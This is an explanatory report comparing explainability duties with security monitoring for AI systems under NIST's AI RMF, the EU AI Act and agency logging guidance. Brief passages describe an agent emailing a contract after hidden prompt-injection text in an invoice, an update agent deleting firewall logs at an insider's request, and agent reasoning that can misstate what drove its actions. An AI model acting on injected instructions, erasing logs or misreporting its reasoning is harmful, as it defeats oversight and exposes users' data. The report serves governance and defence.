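# Explainability requirements for AI systems, and how they differ from security monitoring

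## What it means to explain an AI system and what it means to monitor one

Explainability is how well someone can explain an AI system's workings or outputs to the people who need to understand them. Security monitoring is recording and checking what a system receives, produces and does, so that its operators can detect and respond to attacks, misuse and failures. Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies now ask for both, and an organisation can satisfy one demand while failing the other. For example, a bank can have a record of every loan decision its software has made and still be unable to tell an applicant why they were refused. It can also give every applicant an accurate reason but not notice an intruder copying their files.

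### Two example systems

A bank might use a statistical model to score loan applications. The model calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A company might give a language-model agent access to its email, files and purchasing system. The agent reads a request, calls a tool (such as a search, a database query or a payment), reads the result and selects the next step.

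A log is a time-stamped record of events in a system. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2024 with partners in eight other countries, lists what a useful entry contains, including a timestamp (ideally to the millisecond), an event type, identifiers for the device, session and user, the network addresses at each end, and any command that someone ran. For the loan model, an entry might show that at 10:42 version 3.1 received application 5517 and returned a score of 0.38, below the cut-off, and that a named loan officer opened the file a minute later. An alert is a notice that some pattern in the log has passed a set threshold. For example, it might show that one account submitted 300 nearly identical applications in an hour, with the income field rising slightly each time, which is what someone would do to find the cut-off.

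Neither the entry nor the alert contains a reason for refusing application 5517. An explanation would have to include one, for example that the applicant's debts lowered the score more than anything else, or that the same application would have passed with smaller debts.

An agent produces a much longer log, because one request can set off dozens of steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Suppose the company's agent, while settling a supplier's invoice, emails a contract to an outside address. The log holds the request, the text of the invoice, the email and its recipient. The alert shows that the agent has never written to that address before, and staff want to know why it did so now.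 A user may have asked for it in an earlier message. The invoice may have contained hidden text instructing the agent to send the file, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may have mixed up two contacts with similar names. The log may well contain the evidence needed to tell which of these happened, but someone has to investigate, for instance by running the task again with the suspicious sentence removed from the invoice.

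Agents' logs often include the reasoning that the language model writes out before it acts, which can look like a ready-made explanation. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Features to Actions* that this text is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the tool call that followed and its result, and flagging any mismatch.

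They also tested diagnosis from logs on 50 airline customer-service tasks. A separate language model read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. The model marked the agent as losing track of the state of the task in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and the percentages imply 19 failures, while the paper reports 22. The comparison with SHAP, an older, standard technique for scoring how much each input contributed to an output, is more useful. Applied to the same table of broken rules, SHAP sensibly ranked which faults mattered overall, but it did not diagnose any single run, and explaining an agent's failure requires finding the step where the run went wrong.

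### What the words mean

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a specification from the international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects the definitions that financial authorities use. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's principles concern whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. The paper itself ties interpretability to a model's inner workings and explainability to the reasons for its output, and notes that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the two words the other way round.

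An *explanation* is information that answers a particular person's question about why or how a system produced an output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines the word more loosely, so that even a wrong or unintelligible explanation counts as one. It then adds two tests: the intended recipient must understand the explanation, and the explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Most researchers call the latter property *faithfulness*. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the decision was right. The loan model may reject someone who would have repaid, and the bank may still explain that rejection accurately. Understanding and faithfulness can also conflict. The paper gives the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which everyone understands at once but which leaves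 out why the forecasters issued it.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation of a complex model to compare with. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts what the model will do on a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. For example, an observer who has learned that application 5517 failed because of debt should expect a large cut in debt to raise the score. However, an explanation could pass the test by naming a factor that is only correlated with the real cause, as long as the two change together in the altered cases.

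*Explainability* depends on the audience, and the formal ISO/IEC definition includes the phrase "a given human audience". It is also a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it. *Interpretability*, in machine-learning research, means understanding what a model computes internally. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the circuits, or subsets of internal connections, behind a given behaviour. *Transparency* usually means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, data, limits and use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for models whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. A bank that publishes the list of data its loan model uses is transparent in the ordinary sense, even if it hasn't explained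 any of the model's decisions.

### Readable models, black boxes, and the scope of an explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. A person can follow a small decision tree branch by branch (if debts exceed 40 per cent of income and the applicant has missed a payment, refuse). A deep neural network is a black box because its many parameters interact in ways that nobody can trace back to rules. Whether a person can follow a model depends partly on its size. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, so a tree with a thousand branches, though readable in principle, is hard to follow in practice.

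For black boxes, organisations use *post hoc explanation*, in which a separate method produces the explanation after the developers have built the model or after it has given its output. Many of these methods need no access to the model's internals. They alter the inputs, measure how the output changes, and fit a simpler description to the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this description may misstate the basis of a decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or mislead while looking plausible. Researchers disagree about how often anyone needs a black box. A common view is that readable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues review, argues that in many cases they are just as accurate, and that high-stakes decisions should use a readable model unless someone can show that no equally accurate one exists.

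Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of application 5517. A *global* explanation covers the whole model: which factors matter, in which direction, and for whom. Logistic regression, a common readable choice for credit scoring, shows how the two relate. The model computes

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

and converts the total into a probability of repayment, where each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is a fixed weight. The weights are the same for everyone, so they form a global explanation. The products bᵢxᵢ for one applicant show what each fact added to or took from that applicant's total, which is a local explanation. In a black box the two can come apart, because a factor that hardly matters on average may decide a particular case.

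### Who wants to know

ISO/IEC list about a dozen kinds of stakeholder, including developers and data providers. Four audiences matter most for legal and regulatory requirements.

| Audience | Question about the loan model | Question about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would have changed the result? | Why did the agent send my contract to a stranger? |
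| Human overseer | Should I follow this recommendation or override it? | Should I let this next step go ahead? |
| Validator or auditor | Does the model behave sensibly across all applicants, including unusual ones? | Which component or instruction caused the failure, and will it happen again? |
| Regulator | Does the bank's use of the model comply with the law, and can the bank show it? | Who answers for the agent's actions, and were the controls adequate? |

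Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that individual customers mostly want local explanations, while validators and regulators care more about global ones. For example, a refused applicant can use the statement that 15 per cent less debt would have secured the mortgage, but it is of very little use to a validator, who has to consider thousands of other applicants.

The overseer also needs a local explanation, but needs it before the decision takes effect and usually quickly. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan officer who has always reviewed credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order, and who now also receives an AI recommendation with a list of risk factors. The bank has to add a step for weighing those factors against the usual criteria, train the officer to do it, and record how the explanation affected the outcome. An overseer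 also has to know when the model has been given a case it can't handle reliably. Phillips and colleagues make this a separate principle. In their example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

### The monitoring cycle

Security monitoring starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, how it might fail, and what the organisation would lose. The bank might worry about applicants who probe for the cut-off, or an employee who edits scores. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an update agent with permission to write anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. An organisation whose threat model includes this case will follow the guidance by preventing agents from writing to logs and sending any request to delete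 logs to a human.

The threat model determines what to log and how long to keep it. Storage periods matter because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's logging guidance.

Detection means checking the log against fixed rules or a baseline of normal activity. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence, an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, and an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or breaches law or security policy. Most events are harmless. A login at three in the morning may come from an attacker or from an employee with a deadline, and an analyst has to find out which.

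In the response stage, staff contain the damage, remove the cause and restore what was lost. For the agent, that might mean revoking its credentials, recalling the email if possible and telling the supplier. Staff then update the threat model with what they learned. NIST used to draw incident response as a circle, with a review after each incident, because it assumed that incidents were rare and over in a day or two. It dropped that diagram in its 2025 guidance because recovery now often takes weeks or months, and it advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they have them.

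### Why monitoring can work without a reason

None of these stages requires anyone to know why a model computed what it did. Detection needs a description of what is normal or permitted. When the agent tries to send a contract to an unknown address, the company is right to block the message and suspend the agent, whether the cause was an attack, a user's request or a mix-up over names. Some newer monitors, called activation probes, read a model's internal activity, but they too only have to recognise a pattern.

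Conventional security has long used abnormal behaviour to detect attacks. Since mid-2021, a hacking group known as Volt Typhoon has targeted critical infrastructure almost entirely with tools already on its victims' machines, which leaves defenders little malicious software to look for. The logging guidance notes that the group's behaviour is still abnormal compared with business as usual, so defenders can write rules to detect it.

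Monitoring for departures from a baseline misses some problems that explanation would help with. A loan model that has treated one group of applicants unfairly since its first day never departs from its baseline, because the unfairness is part of the baseline. In a case described in the 2026 guidance on agents, an attacker takes over a trusted agent's identity and leaves records that look legitimate. Faults also do not always lead to failure. In the airline tests of Chaduvula and colleagues, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent). An incident can be contained before its cause is known, but preventing a repeat usually requires knowing the cause, so NIST includes root cause analysis in incident response. In an ordinary breach, that means finding the stolen password or the unpatched server. According to the 2026 guidance, when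 several agents share a task, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can make the outcome hard to explain.

### Where the two traditions came from

The demand for explanations is partly legal. Phillips and colleagues trace it to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US statute of 1970, and to Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law. The research field of explainable AI grew as complex models replaced rule-based systems and decision trees that people could read. Two of its best-known post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. For most of the past decade, researchers in the field concentrated on explaining single predictions by models like the bank's.

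Monitoring comes from information security, whose practitioners assume an adversary and try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, which draws on guidance from 2011, describes the aim as "ongoing awareness" of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. The 2026 guidance from six agencies calls for organisations to handle AI within existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are IT systems. Security teams therefore already had job titles, tools and a working definition of an incident when they began to work on AI. Explainability has no equally settled practices, and Ramachandram and colleagues found that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate an explanation or which measures to use.

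## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST developed it under a 2020 US law. The framework treats security and explainability as separate properties of a system and suggests separate work on each.

### The four functions

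NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to a summary of the framework, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026). Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome, such as having a procedure in place or a test on record.

GOVERN covers the organisation as a whole. A bank would write policies, keep an inventory of its AI systems and make its executives responsible for decisions about their risks. MAP covers the context of one system. For the loan model, the bank would record the model's purpose, the people it affects, the laws that apply and its knowledge limits. The bank should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. MEASURE covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. MANAGE covers what the bank does with the results, including which risks it treats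 first, which it accepts, and how it responds to and recovers from incidents.

NIST says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Most users would start with GOVERN and then move to MAP, but an organisation may choose among the subcategories and perform the functions in any order. A bank can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework even if it has skipped the subcategory on explanation.

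### Security and explainability as separate entries

The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" are separate entries. The other five cover validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, and a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events. Typical security concerns are inputs crafted to make a model err, tampering with training data, and theft of models or data. Explainability is about whether people can understand what a system does and produces. NIST recognises that a system can have some of these characteristics and lack others, and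 gives "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as one undesirable combination.

NIST also sees a practical link between the two entries, because explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. But its stated reason for wanting explainability is narrower. It assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This is only part of the problem, since a loan model that treats one group unfairly is still harmful once everyone understands it, although understanding may help someone notice and correct the unfairness.

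The chapter distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. For application 5517, "what happened" is that version 3.1 returned a score of 0.38, below the cut-off. The "how" is that the model calculated a weighted sum and converted it into a probability. The "why" is that the applicant's debts were high, and the score means that, by the model's estimate, about 38 in 100 such applicants will repay.

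NIST uses "interpretability" differently from researchers, who use it for the study of a model's internal computations. That study would fall under NIST's definition of explainability, "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Tracing a circuit in a neural network would help explain how the model produced an output of 0.38, but it might not help a loan officer understand what that number means. A bank that asks a supplier for an "interpretable" model should therefore specify which sense it means.

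### MEASURE 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9 compared

The subcategories on monitoring, security and explanation all belong to MEASURE 2, the category for evaluating trustworthy characteristics. NIST's companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for each on its *Measure* page. The last row of the table applies those suggestions to the loan model.

| | MEASURE 2.4 | MEASURE 2.7 | MEASURE 2.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
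| Subject | Behaviour of the system in production | Security and resilience | Explanation of the model and interpretation of its output |
| Suggested actions | Compare live data and results with pre-deployment tests; set alerts for anomalies; check outputs against later outcomes | Run red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers; track anomalous events, downtime, response times and the time needed to bypass a control | Use readable models where possible; test explanations for fidelity, consistency and clarity; document the model's type, data and decision thresholds |
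| Evidence for the loan model | A monthly comparison of applicants' incomes and scores with the test data, and of predicted with actual repayment | A report on how many near-identical applications testers submitted before the bank blocked them, and how quickly staff reacted | The weights and cut-off, a check that the stated reasons match the model's behaviour, and the results of asking applicants to read sample refusals |

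If unemployment rose and applicants' incomes fell, the evidence for MEASURE 2.4 would show the change, which NIST calls drift, even though nobody had attacked the system. Monitoring in NIST's sense is therefore broader than security monitoring, which draws on both 2.4 and 2.7. If the bank's refusal letters named the wrong factor, the incomes, scores, repayments and red-team report would all look normal, and only the work under 2.9 would be likely to find the error.

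The three subcategories overlap somewhat. The suggested actions for 2.9 include producing audit logs and testing for changes in the model over time, which are also monitoring tasks. The Playbook's section on 2.7 includes a question about how an organisation will ensure explainability if a third party built its AI. Some of what matters to a refused applicant falls outside all three. NIST recommends under MEASURE 2.8, on transparency and accountability, that organisations test explanations with the people subject to decisions so that they can seek recourse. MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for them to report problems and appeal.

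The subcategories also differ in how much they require. Under MEASURE 2.6, on safety, an organisation has to demonstrate that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance it has set for itself. MEASURE 2.7 and 2.9 have no such threshold. An organisation has to evaluate and document security under 2.7, and under 2.9 it has to explain, validate and document the model and interpret its output in context.

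### Four principles and one refusal letter

For what a good explanation looks like, the framework refers readers to the *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Phillips and colleagues, which NIST published in 2021 as report IR 8312. The principles are:

1. **Explanation.** The system gives evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
2. **Meaningful.** Individual users can understand the explanations.
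3. **Explanation accuracy.** The explanations correctly reflect how the system generated the output.
4. **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Suppose the bank writes to the person who submitted application 5517: "We refused your application because your debts are 45 per cent of your income. We would have approved it at 30 per cent."

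The letter satisfies the explanation principle because it gives a reason, and it would do so even if the reason were false. When NIST asked for comments on a draft, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), who all worked at the software vendor Truera, objected in *Comment Template for First Public Draft* that this principle did not address the quality of explanations, including whether they capture causal influence. The accuracy principle covers part of the objection, but the point about causes is a good one, as the arithmetic below shows.

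Whether the letter is meaningful depends on the reader. Most applicants could probably follow it, though the bank would have to ask some of them to be sure.

The bank can check whether the letter is accurate. Suppose the model is a logistic regression with a cut-off of 0.50, and each percentage point of debt relative to income has a weight of −0.04. A score of 0.38 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.38/0.62), or about −0.49. Reducing debts from 45 to 30 per cent of income adds 15 × 0.04 = 0.60, which raises the log-odds to about 0.11. The score is then about 0.53, above the cut-off, so the letter's second sentence is correct.

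The first sentence is harder to judge. Debts took 45 × 0.04 = 1.80 off the applicant's total, more than anything else did. But if a missed payment took off another 0.70, then without it the total would have been 0.21 and the score about 0.55, and the applicant would have passed with the same debts. The letter is accurate in what it states, but it omits this factor. The bank could reply that debt is the more useful reason to give, because an applicant can pay off debts but cannot undo a missed payment. Someone who wanted to check the bank's records for a payment wrongly marked as missed would disagree.

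The letter contains no evidence about knowledge limits. If the applicant earns all their income abroad and the model's training data included nobody like that, the model will still return a score, and the bank can still write an accurate letter about it. Rewording the letter would not fix this, because the knowledge limits principle applies to the system. The bank needs a check that compares each application with the range of the training data before scoring it. This is close to the anomaly detection NIST suggests for monitoring under MEASURE 2.4, so here one control would serve both explainability and monitoring.

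Human decision-makers might not follow the four principles any better than machines do. In their 2020 draft, Phillips and colleagues assessed how well people's explanations follow the principles, as a baseline for comparison with machines.

### Trade-offs

NIST warns that organisations can face difficult choices between characteristics of trustworthy AI. For example, interpretability can conflict with privacy or predictive accuracy, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

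A bank's explanations could conflict with privacy if it explained loan refusals by describing the most similar past borrowers who had defaulted. Applicants would find this easy to follow, but it could reveal other customers' finances. Interpretability would conflict with accuracy if a black box predicted defaults slightly better than the logistic regression. If Rudin is right that readable models are often just as accurate, this second conflict will come up less often than banks expect. A bank can check by building both models and comparing their accuracy.

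Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST does not think measurement can settle what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify. None of its three examples is a trade-off between explainability and security, although the Playbook advises organisations to protect their models against people who game the explanation process.

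### The missing thresholds

The framework is often criticised for naming explainability as a goal without specifying methods or thresholds. The framework itself names no methods, but the *Measure* page of the Playbook lists several kinds of readable model, including decision trees, rule-based models and generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input). For other models, it suggests visualisations, feature importance and model extraction, which means fitting a simpler model to a complex one. It cautions that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems", and lists properties to test them for, including fidelity and resistance to manipulation.

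NIST sets no thresholds for how faithful an explanation must be or how many applicants must understand it, and does not specify how to measure either. The Playbook includes a question about what level of explainability a system's purpose requires, but leaves the answer to the organisation. One bank could submit a feature-importance chart as its evidence for MEASURE 2.9 while another spent months testing refusal letters on applicants, and the framework would give an auditor no grounds for failing the first. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation may even choose not to measure some characteristics, as long as it properly documents this.

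NIST would say that it deliberately set no single threshold for explainability. The framework is voluntary and covers every sector, so any single threshold would be wrong for most users. A film recommender and a loan model, for example, need different levels of explanation. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist, such as the legal duties US lenders have about the reasons they give to refused applicants. Where there are no such rules, it expects organisations to define a reasonable tolerance. It also leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement.

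Context is a good basis for deciding how much explanation is enough, but a less convincing one for measuring explanations. A bank can use context to decide how faithful its explanations must be, but not to find out whether they are, and banks and hospitals alike could use a shared test. NIST admits that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure trustworthiness. The framework has the same gap for security, since MEASURE 2.7 sets no threshold either, but there NIST can refer readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and other established guidance. For explainability, it refers them to IR 8312 and a report on the psychology of explanation. NIST also left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

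Organisations that want more help with methods can turn to ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, the international specification on explainability. It begins with what different stakeholders want from an explanation, describes approaches and methods for providing it, and gives guidance on where each one applies in a system's life cycle. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects still under development, where it is too early for a full international standard. The guidance would help a bank choose a method, but the bank would still have to decide how good the explanations need to be.

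### Revisions and companion documents

NIST is replacing the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page. This affects GOVERN 3, whose heading includes workforce diversity, but none of those subjects appears in MEASURE 2.4, 2.7 or 2.9. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of the new version, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is now also the title of NIST's general page on AI. The draft's diagram keeps the four functions. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version.

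Companion documents called profiles apply NIST's frameworks to particular technologies or sectors. In July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including information security but not explainability. Because the profile supplements the framework, MEASURE 2.9 still applies to generative systems. If a chatbot invented a reason for refusing a loan, that would fall under another of the 12 risks, confabulation, which means stating falsehoods confidently. A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage, with a concept note announced in April 2026 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

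*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), builds on the Cybersecurity Framework instead. Its three main subjects all concern security: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A preliminary draft came out in December 2025, and a roadmap that NIST presented in May 2026 also included a fuller public draft and a final version.

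The profile does not contain thresholds either. The law firm Covington notes in *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the profile gives no specific instructions for achieving the outcomes it recommends. It does rank them as high, moderate or foundational priorities and cites technical references for achieving them. Security teams therefore get an order of priority, which MEASURE 2.9 does not give the people responsible for explanations.

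NIST's security guidance is also newer than its explainability guidance. In November 2026, NIST issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. The four principles of explanation date from 2021, before language-model agents like the one that emailed the supplier's contract were in common use.

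## The EU AI Act and its draft technical standards

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the European Union. Like NIST's framework, it treats explanation, record-keeping and security separately, but it is binding law. Most of its duties for high-risk systems are backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

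Some high-risk systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists those uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model is high-risk. The same entry exempts models that detect financial fraud. The company's agent, which reads email and pays invoices, falls outside all eight areas. If the company began using the agent to filter job applications, it would become high-risk, and under Article 25 the company would take on its provider's duties.

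A provider is the party that places a system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer is the party that uses it. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

### Who owes what to whom

| Provision | Duty | When | Type of duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider owes authorities technical documentation | Before the system goes on the market or into service, then for ten years | A record, which includes a general explanation of the system |
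| Article 12 | The provider must build in automatic logging; provider and deployer must both keep the logs they control | Throughout the system's life; at least six months for each log | A record |
| Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer a system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | On supplying the system | An explanation, though how much of one is open to dispute |
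| Article 14 | The provider owes the deployer the means for people to oversee the system | While the system is in use | An explanation, plus the power to intervene |
| Article 15(5) | The provider must make the system resilient to attack | Throughout the system's life | A defence |
| Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation of a decision | After the decision, with no deadline in the text | An explanation |

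### Documentation and logs

The technical documentation must be clear enough for a national authority, or an independent assessor known as a notified body, to check whether the system complies.

Annex IV requires the provider to describe, at a minimum, the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a logistic regression, a bank could cover much of this with a list of the weights and a note on how it chose the cut-off, which together form a global explanation. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the quoted phrase can hardly mean the relevance of each one separately. Annex IV has no definition that settles whether a chart of the most influential inputs is enough.

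The provider must also record its decisions about trade-offs between the technical solutions it adopted to comply. NIST only recommends that organisations resolve trade-offs transparently. If a bank chose a black-box model over a slightly less accurate but readable one, a regulator could look for the reasons in this record. The Annex IV entry on security, by contrast, reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place".

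The refused applicant receives none of this documentation. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. However, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the documentation does not show whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, those bodies can ask the regulator to test the system.

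Under Article 12, the provider must design the system to automatically record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, or helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list explaining a decision to someone as a purpose of these records.

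The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a loan model, the provider decides which events to log for the three purposes.

The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short, given the Australian Signals Directorate's estimate that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. It would also be too short for an applicant who asked about a refusal a year later. Banks must keep the logs with the records they hold under financial services law, which may require longer storage.

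### Interpreting outputs and overseeing the system

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, the oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also state the level of cybersecurity the deployer can expect, so one document serves both the security team and the loan officers. Two entries, both beginning "where applicable", concern explanation directly. They cover the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output.

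Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

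The same person's job therefore involves both monitoring and explanation. The loan officer who opens application 5517 sees a score of 0.38. To interpret it, the officer needs to know that it is an estimated probability of repayment. To decide whether to override it, the officer would also want to know that a missed payment lowered it, in case the bank's record is wrong. Article 14 gives "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of something to take into account, and does not settle whether the screen has to show the missed payment.

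A bank that uses a high-risk AI system meets the Act's duty to monitor the system's operation if it follows the governance rules in EU financial services law. The Act has no similar provision for human oversight or for explanations under Article 86. For a bank that buys its loan model from a supplier, the Act therefore adds more requirements for explanation and oversight than for monitoring.

### Resilience against attack

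Article 15(5) is the most specific of these provisions about what can go wrong. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem:

- **Data poisoning:** someone manipulates the training data.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a ready-made component used in training.
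- **Adversarial examples:** someone crafts an input to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts private information, for example about the training data.
- **Model flaws:** weaknesses in the model itself.

A provider can meet all of these requirements without being able to explain any of its system's outputs. The reference to third parties also may not cover insiders, such as an employee who is allowed to open loan files and then edits a score, although Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in general.

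The Act has a separate category of "serious incident", which is wider than a security incident. It includes deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A loan model that unlawfully disadvantaged one group could therefore cause a serious incident with no attacker involved, and a deployer that identified it would have to inform the provider immediately. However, the security measures under Article 15(5) would probably not help the deployer discover the problem.

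### The explanation owed to the affected person

Only Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

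Suppose the bank wrote: "Our model gave you a score of 0.38. We refuse applications below 0.50, and a loan officer confirmed the result." This describes the system's role quite well, but it is less clear that it gives the main elements of the decision. The bank could argue that the score and the cut-off are the main elements, because Article 86 refers to the elements of the decision, not the workings of the model. The applicant could argue that a score is not meaningful without the debts and the missed payment behind it. The applicant has the better argument, because someone who knows only the score can't correct an error or judge whether to contest the refusal. But Article 86 doesn't list the elements or provide a test for what counts as meaningful.

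The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient affected by the software in a medical device cannot rely on it. It also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. This last limit matters because the GDPR gives people rights over some automated decisions.

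The AI Act's enforcement provisions are weaker for the right to an explanation under Article 86 than for logging. The fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover covers the provider's duties under Articles 11 to 15 and the deployer's duties under Article 26, including log-keeping, but not Article 86. Member states must still lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, and anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority. However, a bank that deletes its logs too early faces a fine set at EU level, while it may not face one for ignoring an applicant's request for an explanation.

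A bank that buys its model must still give the explanation, but the supplier knows how the model works. Article 86 imposes no duty on suppliers, so the bank depends on what the supplier provides under Article 13 or by contract.

### Goals without techniques

None of these articles requires a particular technique for explaining an output or specifies one that would be sufficient. A provider could offer a readable model, SHAP scores, a counterfactual statement such as "15 per cent less debt would have secured the loan", or a well-written manual.

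The same is largely true of security, where Article 15(5) lists attacks but not defences. The Act is more specific in a few places. Overseers must be able to halt a system through a stop button "or a similar procedure", and at least two people must normally verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. These controls govern how people use an output, and they would work equally well if nobody understood the system.

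Article 15(2) of the Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but Article 13 has no equivalent for how well deployers can interpret an output. An organisation has to choose both its method of explanation and its test of whether that method works, as it does under NIST's framework.

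### The timetable after July 2026

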